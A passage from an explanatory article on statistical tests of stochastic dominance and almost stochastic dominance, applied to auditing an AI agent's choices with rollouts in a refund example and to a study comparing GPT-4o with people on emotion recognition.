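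*Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance under General Sampling Schemes* (Linton, Maasoumi and Whang, 2003) describes the first remedy. In 1991 McFadden and two co-authors shuffled outcomes between the options, which requires the options to be interchangeable under the null. Barrett and Donald instead estimated the critical value from the data, for dominance of any order. Lee and Whang describe three versions of their method, all of which impose the least favourable case.

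The simplest way to compute a p-value is to bootstrap from pooled data. The auditor pools all the outcomes, draws n of them with replacement and labels them C, draws m more the same way and labels them A, and recomputes the statistic. Because both samples come from the same pool, any gap between them is due to chance. Alternatively, she can redraw each action's rollouts separately and subtract the original gap from the redrawn gap at every threshold. In a third method, she keeps the original samples and multiplies each rollout's deviation from its sample curve by a random number from a normal distribution. In each case she repeats the procedure many times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions with a statistic at least as large as the one from the original data.

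As the number of rollouts grows, these tests reject a true null at most 5% of the time and detect any fixed violation with a probability that approaches 1. However, detection may take a very large sample. The risky variant violates second-order dominance by one dollar of average shortfall below zero. Shortfalls below 100 dollars vary about three times as much as shortfalls below zero, and this larger variation determines the critical value. The auditor would need roughly 12,000 or more rollouts of each action before an observed violation of one dollar became significant.

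### Adding up violations

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic uses only the threshold where C's sample curve is furthest above the other curve. A Cramér-von Mises statistic squares the excess at every threshold where C's curve is higher and adds up the squares. Bugni and colleagues explain that the maximum is better at finding a large violation over a narrow range, while the sum may be better at finding a small one spread over many thresholds.

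The sum has two drawbacks for an auditor. If she sums over dollars, the result depends on the scale, because a violation between −5,000 and −50 dollars covers far more of the range than one between −50 and 0. She also can't assume that a critical value derived for continuous outcomes is safe for discrete ones. The maximum over a few thresholds is never larger than the maximum over all, but the average over a few can be larger than the average over all. Bugni and colleagues show that Cramér-von Mises tests with such critical values can reject true nulls too often when outcomes are discrete. This matters for agents because their scores are often pass or fail, or a handful of grades.

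### The contact set

A test based on the least favourable case allows for the possibility that the two curves might coincide at every threshold. But if C is much better than A at some threshold, the sample curves will almost never cross there by chance, so the auditor doesn't need to allow for it. Under the null, only the thresholds where the true CDFs coincide, called the contact set, affect the statistic in large samples. Linton, Song and Whang (2008), in *Bootstrap Tests of Stochastic Dominance with Asymptotic Similarity on the Boundary*, use an estimate of this set to get a smaller critical value, which makes violations easier to detect.

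Their procedure starts with the Cramér-von Mises statistic over the whole range. The auditor then keeps only the thresholds where the two sample curves are within a small cutoff of each other, or all of them if none qualify. The cutoff shrinks as the samples grow, but more slowly than the gaps due to chance, so she keeps the thresholds where the true curves coincide. Next she runs the bootstrap, redrawing each sample separately, subtracts the original gaps from the new ones, and adds up the squared excesses at the thresholds she kept. The 95th percentile of these sums is her critical value.

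For the risky variant, the sample gap is 0.02 at the lowest threshold and −0.15 at the next two. Any cutoff between 0.02 and 0.15 in absolute value keeps only the lowest threshold, so the test becomes an ordinary comparison of two loss rates, 12% and 10%. This is only an illustration, because the theory assumes continuous outcomes, but it shows that the extra power comes from dropping the other thresholds.

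| Basis of the critical value | p-value with 460 rollouts of each action | Rollouts of each action before an observed 0.02 is significant |
|---|---|---|
| Equal continuous distributions, exp(−2λ²) | 0.83 | about 7,500 |
| Equal distributions with four outcomes | 0.45 | about 3,900 |
| Lowest threshold only | 0.17 | about 1,300 |

The best method needs less than a fifth as many rollouts as the formula does, but with 460 rollouts, none of the three comes close to rejecting the false claim.

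In simulations, the test in the published version, *An improved bootstrap test of stochastic dominance* (2010), generally has more power than tests using the standard bootstrap or subsampling, which recomputes the statistic on smaller parts of the data. *Modified Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests of stochastic dominance* (Beare and Clarke, 2022) applies the same idea to a rank-based test. In its simulations, the modification can greatly improve power without raising the rate of false rejections, as long as the cutoff is reasonable.

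Too small a cutoff can drop thresholds where the curves really coincide, which makes the critical value too low, while too large a cutoff keeps every threshold and loses the extra power. An auditor should therefore choose the rule for setting the cutoff before she sees the result. Lee and Whang describe a related method, selective recentering, which keeps the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and includes a rule that performed well in simulations. At thresholds where C's sample curve is clearly lower, the method leaves the gap in the bootstrap instead of subtracting it, so those thresholds rarely produce the maximum. With 460 rollouts of each action, "clearly lower" means lower by more than about 0.006. For the risky variant, the method gives the same p-value of about 0.17.

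### Measuring a violation by reweighting

Arvanitis, McGee and Post (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood Tests for Pairwise Stochastic Dominance*, measure the evidence against second-order dominance by calculating how much they would have to reweight the observations for the sample to satisfy it. If a small change is enough, the data are compatible with the null. For the risky variant, the smallest change would count the variant's losing rollouts slightly less and the alternative's slightly more, until both loss rates were 11%.

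Their test also concentrates on the thresholds that matter, by selecting those where C's advantage in average shortfall reaches a local minimum and is close to zero or negative. They prove that when only one threshold matters, the test has the same power against small violations as the contact-set test. When several matter, it can have more power because it accounts for correlation between the evidence at different thresholds. The risky variant has a single violation, at the bottom of the range, so an auditor should not expect much improvement in that case.

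The researchers tried the test on monthly returns from ten stock-index strategies that use options. These strategies give up gains in good months for income or protection in bad ones, so there is little reason to expect any of them to dominate another. The new test rejected substantially more of the possible dominance relations than two older tests, but this counts in its favour only if those relations are false. The simulations are stronger evidence because the researchers knew whether dominance held, and the test had accurate size and high power.

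### What rejection and non-rejection show

A rejection shows, with the stated risk of error, that C's true curve is above A's at some threshold. At least one person who prefers more to less would therefore choose A. The rejection does not show that A dominates C. Perez points out that "C dominates A" and "A dominates C" need separate tests, because the curves may cross. If the auditor rejects both nulls, she has evidence that they do.

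A non-rejection means only that the auditor has not found a violation. C may dominate, the two actions may be identical, or C may be worse somewhere by too little for the test to detect. With two rollouts of each action and no ties, the p-value can't fall below 1/6, even if both outcomes of C are worse than both outcomes of A. An audit of that size at the 5% level would therefore pass every agent if it counted non-rejection as proof of dominance. To establish dominance, the auditor has to start from the null of non-dominance.

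Testing both directions doesn't solve the problem. With 460 rollouts, the test rejects the null that the alternative dominates the risky variant (p ≈ 0.00003), because the alternative's curve is higher by 0.15 at two thresholds. It does not reject the null that the variant dominates the alternative (p = 0.83). The variant does not actually dominate the alternative, even though this pair of results seems to suggest it does.

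The auditor can say that the alternative does not dominate the variant and that she has not found a threshold at which the variant is worse. She should also say how large a violation she could have missed, because a principal who worries about losses would want to know. A one-sided 95% confidence limit on the difference in loss rates is about 5 percentage points, so the variant could lose customers 50 dollars considerably more often than the alternative.

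### Did GPT-4o dominate people at recognising emotions?

*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* drew the tempting conclusion from two tests in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose one of four descriptions of what the person is feeling. The original test has 36 black-and-white photographs, and a newer multiracial version has 37 in colour. The human scores came from an earlier project, with 17,680 people on the original test and 9,295 on the multiracial one. In February 2025 the researchers ran GPT-4o 100 times on each test, 50 times without examples and 50 times with ten solved examples. They pooled the two sets because the difference between them was not significant. On average, GPT-4o answered 90% of the original test correctly and people answered 71%. On the multiracial test the averages were 83% and 62%.

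The p-value of 0.86 mentioned earlier, for the null that GPT-4o dominates people, came from the multiracial test. On the original test it was 0.89, and the researchers again rejected the null that people dominate GPT-4o. They used 2,000 bootstrap samples. The second-order tests gave the same pattern. The researchers interpret a p-value above 0.05 under the null of dominance as support for dominance.

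The large number of human participants did little to make the test more sensitive. With 17,680 people and 100 runs, nm/(n + m) is only 99.4, because it can't exceed the size of the smaller sample. By the formula for continuous outcomes, a violation would have been significant only if GPT-4o's curve rose about 12 percentage points above the human curve. At any score, the violation can't be larger than the share of people who scored higher. The test therefore had almost no chance of detecting a violation confined to the top tenth of human scores.

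Suppose every GPT-4o run had scored exactly 0.86, the 90th percentile for people, on the original test. Up to a tenth of people would have beaten every run, so GPT-4o would not have dominated people. The formula would still have given a p-value of at least about 0.14.

The sample curves cross near the top. At least one person got every item on the original test right, while the best GPT-4o run scored 0.97. On the multiracial test, the best scores were 0.97 for people and 0.92 for GPT-4o. The crossing on the original test is small, since only about 3% of people scored above 0.91, and it does not prove that GPT-4o fails to dominate. If GPT-4o got a perfect score in 3% of runs, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The data can't settle whether GPT-4o dominates. The researchers wanted to compare GPT-4o with expert-level people, but the test is least informative at the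 top of the range, where those people score.

The study does support the narrower claim that people do not dominate GPT-4o on either test and that GPT-4o scored higher over most of the range. GPT-4o was significantly ahead at all nine percentiles the researchers compared, which lay between the 3rd and the 97th. On the original test, its lead shrank from 0.40 at the bottom to 0.04 at the top. The exact figures need checking, because GPT-4o's lowest score on that test is 0.84 in one table but its 3rd percentile is 0.77 in another, and the lowest score can't be higher than the 3rd percentile. With either figure, GPT-4o's weakest runs were far better than the weakest human results, which were below 0.40.

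## Tests that can establish dominance

An auditor who wants to establish dominance must start from the opposite null hypothesis, that C does not dominate A. One of the two hypotheses must be true, so rejecting non-dominance leaves only dominance. Davidson calls the choice between the nulls a "somewhat vexed question". Davidson and Duclos say the null of dominance is popular because people conventionally make the theory that interests them the null, and because dominance is easier to write down than non-dominance.

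Starting from non-dominance makes the test much more demanding, because the auditor needs clear evidence for C at every threshold to establish dominance. Clear evidence against C at a single threshold is enough to refute it.

### The minimum-t test

Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh (1994), in *Testing for Second-Order stochastic dominance of two distributions*, built a test of this kind for second-order dominance over a stated range of thresholds. The first-order version is simpler. With n rollouts of C and m of A, the auditor computes at each threshold

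t(z) = [F̂_A(z) − F̂_C(z)] / √( F̂_A(z)[1 − F̂_A(z)]/m + F̂_C(z)[1 − F̂_C(z)]/n ).

Each t is the sample gap in C's favour divided by its standard error, which estimates how much the gap varies by chance. She takes the smallest t and rejects the null at the 5% level only if that t exceeds 1.645, which a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time.

She doesn't have to correct for testing several thresholds. If C does not dominate A, C's true curve is at or above A's at some threshold z₀. She can reject wrongly only if t(z₀) exceeds 1.645, which happens at most 5% of the time in large samples. Requiring t to exceed 1.645 at the other thresholds too can only make a false rejection rarer.

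The table applies the test to the refund example, assuming that the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities.

| Threshold | Gap in C's favour | t with 100 rollouts of each | t with 140 of each | t with 200 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 1.91 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.49 | 1.76 | 2.11 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 1.64 | 1.95 | 2.32 |

With 200 rollouts of each action, the smallest t is 1.91 and the p-value is 0.028, so the auditor can say that the chosen action dominates the alternative. With 100 of each, the smallest t is 1.35 and the p-value is 0.089, so she can't.

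The risky variant, which the tests in the last section failed to catch, does not pass this one. With 460 rollouts of each action, its t-statistic against the alternative is −0.97 at the lowest threshold. The test uses only the smallest t-statistic, so the variant's large lead at the other two thresholds doesn't change the result.

Switching to second-order dominance would not make the refund test easier. Below zero dollars, the average shortfall depends only on how often each action loses 50 dollars, so the smallest t with 200 rollouts is still 1.91.

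### A bootstrap that satisfies the null

The critical value of 1.645 is conservative. The smallest of several t values is often below t(z₀), so the test rejects true nulls less than 5% of the time, and much less in small samples. Davidson and Duclos confirm this in simulations and use a bootstrap to recover some of the lost power.

A bootstrap for this purpose has to draw from distributions that satisfy the null. Redrawing each sample separately doesn't do that, because C dominates A in the original samples and would usually do so in the new ones. Pooling the outcomes worked for the null of dominance but fails here, because it makes the two distributions equal at every threshold. The minimum would then be large only if chance favoured C at every threshold at once, which rarely happens, so the critical value would be too low.

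Davidson and Duclos prove that a test falsely rejects the null of non-dominance most often when the two curves touch at one threshold and C is strictly better at all the others. Only the comparison where the curves touch can then prevent a false rejection. They construct such a pair of curves from the data.

Their method, empirical likelihood, gives every rollout a weight, with the weights in each sample adding up to 1. The likelihood is the product of all the weights, and it is highest when the rollouts in each sample weigh the same. For a given threshold z, Davidson and Duclos look for the weights with the highest likelihood among those that make the two curves meet at z. If k_C rollouts of C and k_A rollouts of A ended at or below z, each of those k_C rollouts gets the weight

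(k_C + k_A) / [(n + m) × k_C],

and the rest of C's rollouts share the remaining weight equally. The formula for A swaps k_A for k_C in the denominator. Both curves then pass through the pooled share of outcomes at or below z. Davidson and Duclos repeat this for every threshold and keep the one that lowers the likelihood least.

In the refund example with 200 rollouts of each action, that threshold is −50. Ten rollouts of C and 20 of A lost 50 dollars, so the pooled share is 30/400, or 0.075. The weight of each losing rollout is therefore multiplied by 1.5 for C and by 0.75 for A.

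| Threshold | C, observed | A, observed | C, reweighted | A, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.318 | 0.383 |
| 50 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.708 | 0.794 |

The reweighted curves touch at the lowest threshold and nowhere else below the top. The auditor draws 200 rollouts from each reweighted sample, computes the smallest t, and repeats this several hundred times. Her p-value is the share of repetitions in which the smallest t is at least 1.91, the original value.

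By a rough calculation, the bootstrap halves both p-values in the refund example, to about 0.015 with 200 rollouts and about 0.045 with 100. The smaller audit is then borderline, so an auditor should decide which version of the test to use before seeing the data.

The likelihood also provides a test statistic, which is twice the fall in the log-likelihood. Here it is 3.67, and its square root is 1.92, almost the same as the smallest t. Davidson and Duclos found that the two statistics lead to the same conclusions in practice, so an auditor can use the simpler t and take only the weights from the likelihood. A follow-up paper by Davidson extends their method to correlated samples and to second-order dominance, which requires finding the weights numerically.

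### Why continuous outcomes defeat the test

If outcomes are continuous, so that no two rollouts tie, the minimum-t test can never establish dominance over the full range of outcomes. The proof has four steps.

1. The auditor can reject only if C's sample curve is below A's at every threshold she checks. The lowest outcome in the two samples must therefore belong to A.
2. At that outcome, F̂_A is 1/m, because one rollout of A has ended there, and F̂_C is 0.
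3. The gap is 1/m, and its standard error is √[(1/m)(1 − 1/m)/m].
4. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives t = √[m/(m − 1)].

This t is 1.026 with 20 rollouts of A and 1.0000005 with a million. The smallest t can't be larger than this, so it never gets near 1.645. More rollouts don't help, because the evidence at the bottom always consists of a single rollout. The same problem occurs at the top, where only C's best rollout is left. Testing for second-order dominance removes the problem at the top, where it compares means, but not at the bottom.

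A different test statistic would not help either. No test that rejects a true null of non-dominance at most 5% of the time has more power than one that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time. The statistician Roger Berger (1988) proved this for one sample compared with a known distribution. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) report his result in *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* and note that it extends easily to two samples.

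To see why, take any C that dominates A and any test that meets the 5% limit. Alter C so that one rollout in ten million ends in an outcome so bad that A does that badly less than once in ten million rollouts. The altered C does not dominate A, so the test may reject non-dominance for it at most 5% of the time. But in 1,000 rollouts, the added outcome has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, so the test rejects at most 5.01% of the time for the original C. The added outcome could be made rarer still, so the true limit is 5%, which a test could reach by ignoring the rollouts and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

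An auditor can't fix this with better statistics, because no finite number of rollouts rules out a sufficiently rare disaster.

### Why some discrete outcomes escape

The argument fails in the refund example because the worst possible outcome is losing 50 dollars, and the alternative loses that much 10% of the time. The chosen action's loss rate would have to rise from 5% to more than 10% to undo dominance at that threshold, and a few hundred rollouts will often reveal a change that large. Arnold and colleagues show that tests designed for continuous monitoring also need no restriction on the range when the set of possible outcomes is finite and known, provided the curves are at least some minimum distance apart at every threshold below the best outcome.

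A test can establish dominance only if the alternative, A, produces the worst outcome reasonably often and the chosen action, C, produces the best one reasonably often. Suppose the auditor runs each action equally often, and A produces the worst outcome k times while C never does. If the true rates were equal and low, the chance that all k cases would come from A is about 1/2^k. That is 6% for four cases and 3% for five, so she needs at least five. If A produces the worst outcome once in 1,000 rollouts, she would need about 5,000 rollouts of each action to expect five cases, even if C never produced it.

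She could also group a continuous score into a few discrete grades. Davidson and Duclos observe that many researchers do this, sometimes without saying so. Grouping works because it puts more rollouts into the lowest and highest grades. As the grades become finer, the test gets harder to pass, and in the limit it becomes impossible again.

### Restricting the range

Otherwise, the auditor can settle for restricted dominance, which requires C's curve to be below A's only at thresholds between a lower limit z₋ and an upper limit z₊. The conclusion then covers fewer people, namely those whose utility rises only within that range and who therefore don't care how far below z₋ or above z₊ an outcome falls.

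In poverty analysis, there is an ethical case for such limits. Davidson and Duclos argue that no sensible poverty line could be below some very low income, and that everyone under that income is in equally desperate circumstances. On this view, the number of people below it matters, but not exactly how little each of them has. They cite the economist Amartya Sen, for whom escaping poverty means avoiding a particular kind of shame altogether, not just feeling less of it. They also cite the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by its worst-off group instead of its worst-off person, partly because at some point there are no more arguments for drawing finer distinctions.

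Davidson and Duclos extend the idea to banks and insurers. A common measure of an insurer's risk is the probability of ruin, the chance that claims exceed premiums by some date. Comparing two insurers across a range of shortfalls would make it harder for either to look safe by managing its risk at one level. Testing an agent across a range of thresholds likewise makes it harder for its developer to pick the definition of failure that suits its product.

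Restricting the range doesn't solve the problem of missing scores, so Elias and Tabri test the null of non-dominance on the bounds instead of the curves. Suppose that in the refund example, scores are missing for 3% of the 200 rollouts of each action. With worst-case bounds, the t value at the lowest threshold falls from 1.91 to 0.65, and an auditor would need roughly 1,300 rollouts of each action to get it above 1.645.

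### A range set in advance or the widest the data support

The auditor can fix the range before she collects data, based on what the principal cares about. Elias and Tabri do this with the range of feasible poverty lines. Alternatively, she can report the widest range over which the data establish dominance. Unlike a range fixed in advance, this one usually grows with the number of rollouts.

Davidson and Duclos compare household incomes in the United Kingdom in 1999 and the United States in 2000, adjusted for prices and household size, using about 25,000 observations for the UK and 49,600 for the US. At the 5% level, the bootstrap test established that the UK had less poverty at every poverty line from 1,550 to 5,680 dollars. With the version of the test that uses the normal table, the upper end of the range was only 5,577 dollars. At the 10% level, the bootstrap range widened to 1,068 to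 5,784 dollars.

Almost 75,000 observations were not enough to rank the two countries at the lowest incomes. Davidson and Duclos had suggested that a range of 1,500 to 7,500 dollars would include most plausible poverty lines. The range over which the data supported a ranking ended well below 7,500 dollars and excludes a poverty line of 7,000 dollars, which some readers may consider reasonable. That range may also be a little too wide, because the analysis treats the households as independent, although such surveys usually sample them in clusters.

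Searching for the widest range is valid if the auditor does it in a fixed order. Suppose she starts from an upper limit chosen in advance and works downwards until a t value falls below 1.645. Her claim is false only if the range includes a threshold where C's true curve is at or above A's. She gets past the first such threshold only if t is at least 1.645 there, which happens at most 5% of the time. If she starts in the middle and extends the range in both directions, she can go wrong at either end, so she should allow a 2.5% chance of error at each. If she looks at all the t values and then picks the longest run above 1.645, neither guarantee applies.

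### When the excluded tail holds the worst harms

Choosing the range of thresholds after seeing the data can hide an important result. In the refund example with 140 rollouts of each action, the t values at thresholds of −50, 0 and 50 dollars are 1.60, 1.76 and 1.95, so the widest supported range runs from 0 to 50 dollars. An auditor could truthfully report that the chosen action dominates over that range without mentioning that the test did not establish dominance at a loss of 50 dollars, the result a cautious customer would most want to know.

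Restricted dominance still requires C to end at or below z₋ less often than A does, so it limits how often very bad outcomes occur, but not how bad they are. Suppose C loses more than 50 dollars in 1% of rollouts, with those losses averaging 10,000 dollars, while A does so in 3%, with losses averaging 60 dollars. C could dominate A at every threshold from −50 dollars upwards, even though these losses average 100 dollars per rollout under C and 1.80 dollars under A.

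The argument from poverty therefore transfers to agents only where everything below z₋ is equally bad for the principal. That might be true of losses large enough to bankrupt a small firm, since the firm closes either way. It isn't true of losses above 50 dollars when the agent has access to a company's bank account. An auditor who can't defend a lower limit this way could give irreversible harms, such as a deleted database, their own grade at the bottom of the scale and include it in the test. The test would then often fail to establish dominance, because these harms are too rare for it to compare the two actions' rates. If 200 rollouts contain no such harm, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is still 1.5%.

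That result is frustrating, but reporting it is more honest than setting the bottom of the range just high enough to exclude the deleted databases. The auditor can then examine the rare harms separately, for instance by checking what the agent has permission to do. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues call the choice of interval "somewhat arbitrary". They prefer to keep the whole range and measure how far the data depart from dominance, an approach related to almost stochastic dominance.

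### Three verdicts

An auditor can test both nulls on the same rollouts. She rejects dominance only if C's sample curve is above A's somewhere in the range, and she rejects non-dominance only if C's sample curve is below A's everywhere in the range. She can't reject both if she uses the same range for both tests, so there are three possible verdicts: dominance established, dominance refuted, or undecided.

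Davidson and Duclos illustrate this with three possible outcomes, where only the gaps at the lower two matter. A sample establishes dominance when both gaps are clearly in C's favour, and refutes it when at least one is clearly against C. It leaves the question undecided when one gap is close to zero and the other is either close to zero or in C's favour, which is an L-shaped band between the other two regions.

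Running both tests at the 5% level doesn't double the risk of error. C either dominates A or does not, so only one of the two definite verdicts can be wrong, and the auditor reaches that wrong verdict at most about 5% of the time. The table gives the verdicts for the refund example, again with observed frequencies equal to the true probabilities. The p-values for the null of dominance come from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov formula, and those for the null of non-dominance come from the standard normal distribution.

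| Claim | Rollouts of each action | p-value, null of dominance | p-value, null of non-dominance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action dominates alternative | 200 | 1 | 0.03 | Established |
| Chosen action dominates alternative | 100 | 1 | 0.09 | Undecided |
| Risky variant dominates alternative | 460 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Undecided |
| Risky variant dominates alternative | 7,500 | just under 0.05 | above 0.99 | Refuted |
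| Alternative dominates risky variant | 460 | 0.00003 | above 0.99 | Refuted |

The claim that GPT-4o dominates people at recognising emotions would also remain undecided if tested over the full range of scores. The sample curves cross near the top of the range, so the auditor could not reject non-dominance, however far ahead GPT-4o was elsewhere.

Even when a test establishes dominance, the result applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. C can dominate A in pooled data without dominating it in any single context. In an example adapted from Arnold and colleagues, an agent faces two equally common contexts. In both, C leads to a bad outcome 25% of the time, a middling one 50% of the time and a good one 25% of the time. In the first context, A always leads to the middling outcome. In the second, A leads to the bad outcome 60% of the time and the good one 40% of the time. C dominates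 A in neither context, because a cautious principal could prefer A in the first and a risk-seeking one could prefer it in the second. But in the pooled data, A's outcomes are bad 30% of the time and good 20% of the time, compared with 25% each for C, so C dominates.

More rollouts will often settle an undecided case, but not always. Suppose a bank error costs the customer 50 dollars in 2% of cases, whichever action the agent takes, and nothing else causes such a loss. The two curves then coincide at the lowest threshold. If C is better at the other thresholds, it dominates A, because the definition allows equality. But even with a million rollouts, each test will reject at most about 5% of the time, so at least nine audits in ten will end undecided. The auditor would do better to report a confidence interval for the difference in loss rates. With 5,000 rollouts of each action, the interval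 would extend about half a percentage point on either side of the estimate.

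## Almost stochastic dominance and its use in comparing AI models

Strict dominance fails if there is any violation, however small. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, give an extreme example. One option pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, while the other pays one dollar for certain. Neither dominates, because someone who cared only about having at least one dollar would take the certain dollar. Leshno and Levy doubt that any real person would. They propose almost stochastic dominance, which measures the violation and allows it below a stated limit. A test can establish this weaker relation, unlike strict dominance over the full range of a continuous outcome.

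### The area ratio

Let V be the area between the two CDFs where C's curve is higher than A's, and G the area where C's curve is lower. Leshno and Levy's violation ratio is

V / (V + G).

C almost dominates A if the ratio is at most a chosen limit, which must be below 0.5. In the million-dollar example, the ratio is about one in a hundred million.

The risky variant's curve is 0.02 above the alternative's between −50 and 0 dollars, so V is 0.02 × 50 = 1. It is 0.15 below the alternative's between 0 and 100 dollars, so G is 0.15 × 100 = 15. The ratio V/(V + G) is 1/16, or 0.0625, so the variant almost dominates the alternative at a limit of 0.1. Against the chosen action, V is 3.5 and G is 5, which gives a ratio of 0.41, so the variant does not almost dominate the chosen action at the same limit.

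The difference between the two means is G − V, so the ratio exceeds 0.5 exactly when C has the lower mean. Almost dominance by C at any permitted limit therefore guarantees that C's mean is at least as high as the other mean.

The ratio also identifies the people who would agree with the ranking. Suppose a person values a dollar at most k times as much in one part of the range as in another. The worst case for C is that she puts the highest value on dollars in the region where C's curve is higher, and the lowest value on dollars everywhere else. Her expected utility from C still matches her expected utility from A as long as kV is no larger than G, or

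k ≤ G/V = 1/ratio − 1.

For the variant, k is 15 against the alternative and 1.43 against the chosen action. The loss-averse customer described earlier stopped preferring the variant at the same two values. The ratio extends both results from this kind of customer to everyone whose value for a dollar varies by no more than the stated factor.

Leshno and Levy call the people outside this group extreme, which is not always fair. Economists routinely use logarithmic utility, but the rule excludes it on any range that reaches down to zero, because the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as wealth approaches zero. If a person with logarithmic utility could end up with anything between 1,000 and 100,000 dollars, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to her at the bottom of that range as at the top. The rule is guaranteed to hold for her only if its limit is 1/101 or less.

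The ratio shrinks when the decision is repeated. If a customer has two independent refund claims and cares about the total, the ratio for the variant against the alternative falls from 0.0625 to about 0.008. Leshno and Levy use a similar argument for holding shares over long periods. In their example, the ratio for shares against bonds approaches zero as the number of periods grows. They accept that some investors, including those with constant relative risk aversion, would make the same choice over fifty years as over one.

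### Testing the ratio and choosing the limit

*Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2024) uses the null hypothesis that the true ratio is at or above the limit, so a rejection establishes almost dominance. The auditor computes the ratio from her rollouts and uses the bootstrap to estimate how much it varies by chance. She rejects if the ratio is further below the limit than this variation can explain. A formula based on the normal distribution could in principle replace the bootstrap, but Baíllo and colleagues found that it needs very large samples to be accurate.

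The ordinary bootstrap fails if the two true curves coincide over a stretch of outcomes. Sample curves differ there by chance, and every such difference adds to the total area, whichever curve is higher. An agent's decisions can easily produce such a stretch. In the earlier example, a bank error costs customers 50 dollars equally often under both actions, so the curves coincide from −50 to 0 dollars. Baíllo and colleagues provide a corrected bootstrap that finds these stretches with a cutoff, as the contact-set test does, and handles them separately.

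The limit determines both what the claim means and how hard it is to support. The table shows this for the claim that the risky variant almost dominates the alternative. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities and uses a 5% significance level.

| Limit | Largest factor by which the value of a dollar may vary | Is the claim true? | Rollouts of each action to establish it |
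|---|---|---|---|
| just under 0.5 | 1 | yes | about 60 |
| 0.25 | 3 | yes | about 200 |
| 0.1 | 9 | yes | about 3,900 |
| 0.05 | 19 | no | none |

When the limit is near 0.5, the test is little more than a comparison of means, and Baíllo and colleagues point out that at 0.5 every pair of distributions gets a ranking. An auditor with 200 rollouts could therefore be able to report almost dominance with a limit of 0.25 but not with a limit of 0.1, so she should fix the limit before she sees the data.

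Leshno and Levy say that the limit is subjective and suggest an experiment to find one. The experimenter shows people two gambles, one of which would dominate the other except for a slight violation, and raises that gamble's top prize until 95% of them choose it. The ratio at that point becomes the limit. An auditor works for a particular principal, so she can set the limit more directly by asking how many times more a dollar could matter to that principal in the worst case than in the best. If the answer is k, the limit is 1/(k + 1). A developer who picks the limit for its own product would be answering that question for the principal.

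Second-order versions of the ratio need more care. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample to Leshno and Levy's main theorem about risk-averse people and replaces their definition of almost second-degree dominance. *Almost Dominance* (2023) extends the approach to higher orders and defines a coefficient that identifies every limit at which one distribution almost dominates another.

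A natural second-order ratio compares average shortfalls below each threshold, just as the first-order ratio compares CDFs. For the variant against the alternative, it is about 0.04 on the range from −50 to 100 dollars. But the shortfalls still differ by 14 dollars at every threshold above 100, so the total area between them grows as the range is extended. Extending it to 200 dollars lowers the ratio to about 0.014, even though no outcome exceeds 100 dollars. A report using this ratio should therefore state the range and explain it.

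### The quantile index

The other measure uses quantile levels instead of dollars. An action's quantile at level t is the outcome that a share t of its rollouts end at or below. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues define an index, γ, as the share of levels between 0 and 1 at which C's quantile is lower than A's. If γ is 0, C dominates A. If it is 0.05, C's quantile is at least as high as A's at 95% of levels.

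An action can have a higher mean outcome than another and still do worse at many quantiles. Suppose action A's outcomes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and action C's with mean 0.337 and standard deviation 1.5. Where A's quantile is x, C's is 0.337 + 1.5x, which is lower than x whenever x is below −0.674. This covers the bottom quarter of A's distribution, so γ, the share of quantile levels at which C is lower than A, is 0.25, even though C's mean is higher by a third of A's standard deviation. With 200 rollouts of each action, a comparison of means would usually find C significantly better, but at the 5th percentile C's outcome is −2.13 and A's is −1.64.

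Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues illustrate γ with athletes who follow an old or a new training programme. If γ is 0.05, 95% of athletes do better under the new one, assuming that they finish in the same order under both. That assumption has no equivalent for most agents, so an auditor can't treat γ as the share of customers who would have been better off with the alternative.

To test γ, Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues assume smooth distributions whose quantile curves cross exactly once. The crossing point gives the estimate of γ, and the bootstrap estimates its error. The estimate becomes unstable when the curves cross at a shallow angle, which happens when two actions have nearly the same spread. Refund outcomes with four possible values don't meet the assumptions.

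A related index from the same researchers, which needs no such assumption about crossings, is the largest amount by which C's CDF exceeds A's. The one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the same quantity, and it is never larger than γ. It equals the share of rollouts that the auditor would have to discard from both the bottom of C's results and the top of A's for the rest of C's results to dominate the rest of A's. In a survey of American 12-year-olds, removing the shortest 4.6% of girls and the tallest 4.6% of boys was enough for the girls' heights to dominate the boys'. Dominance in the other direction required removing 12.3%.

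Here too, the auditor takes a large violation as the null hypothesis and tries to reject it. For the risky variant against the alternative, the observed excess is 0.02. With 460 rollouts of each action, the basic version of the test gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 0.074 for the true excess. She could then claim that the variant comes within 0.1 of dominating the alternative, but she could not claim that it comes within 0.05.

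### How each measure can mislead

Suppose that the worst outcome in the refund example is a loss larger than 50 dollars, while every probability stays the same.

| Worst outcome (dollars) | Variant's mean minus alternative's mean | Area ratio | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| −500 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| −1,000 | −5 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

With a loss of 1,000 dollars, V is 20 and G is still 15, so the ratio is 20/35. The variant almost dominated the alternative before and now has a lower mean, but γ is still 0.02. It would be the same if the worst outcome were the loss of the customer's house. A small γ therefore doesn't show whether the principal could bear the outcomes at the quantiles where C is worse, and those outcomes are often the reason for the audit.

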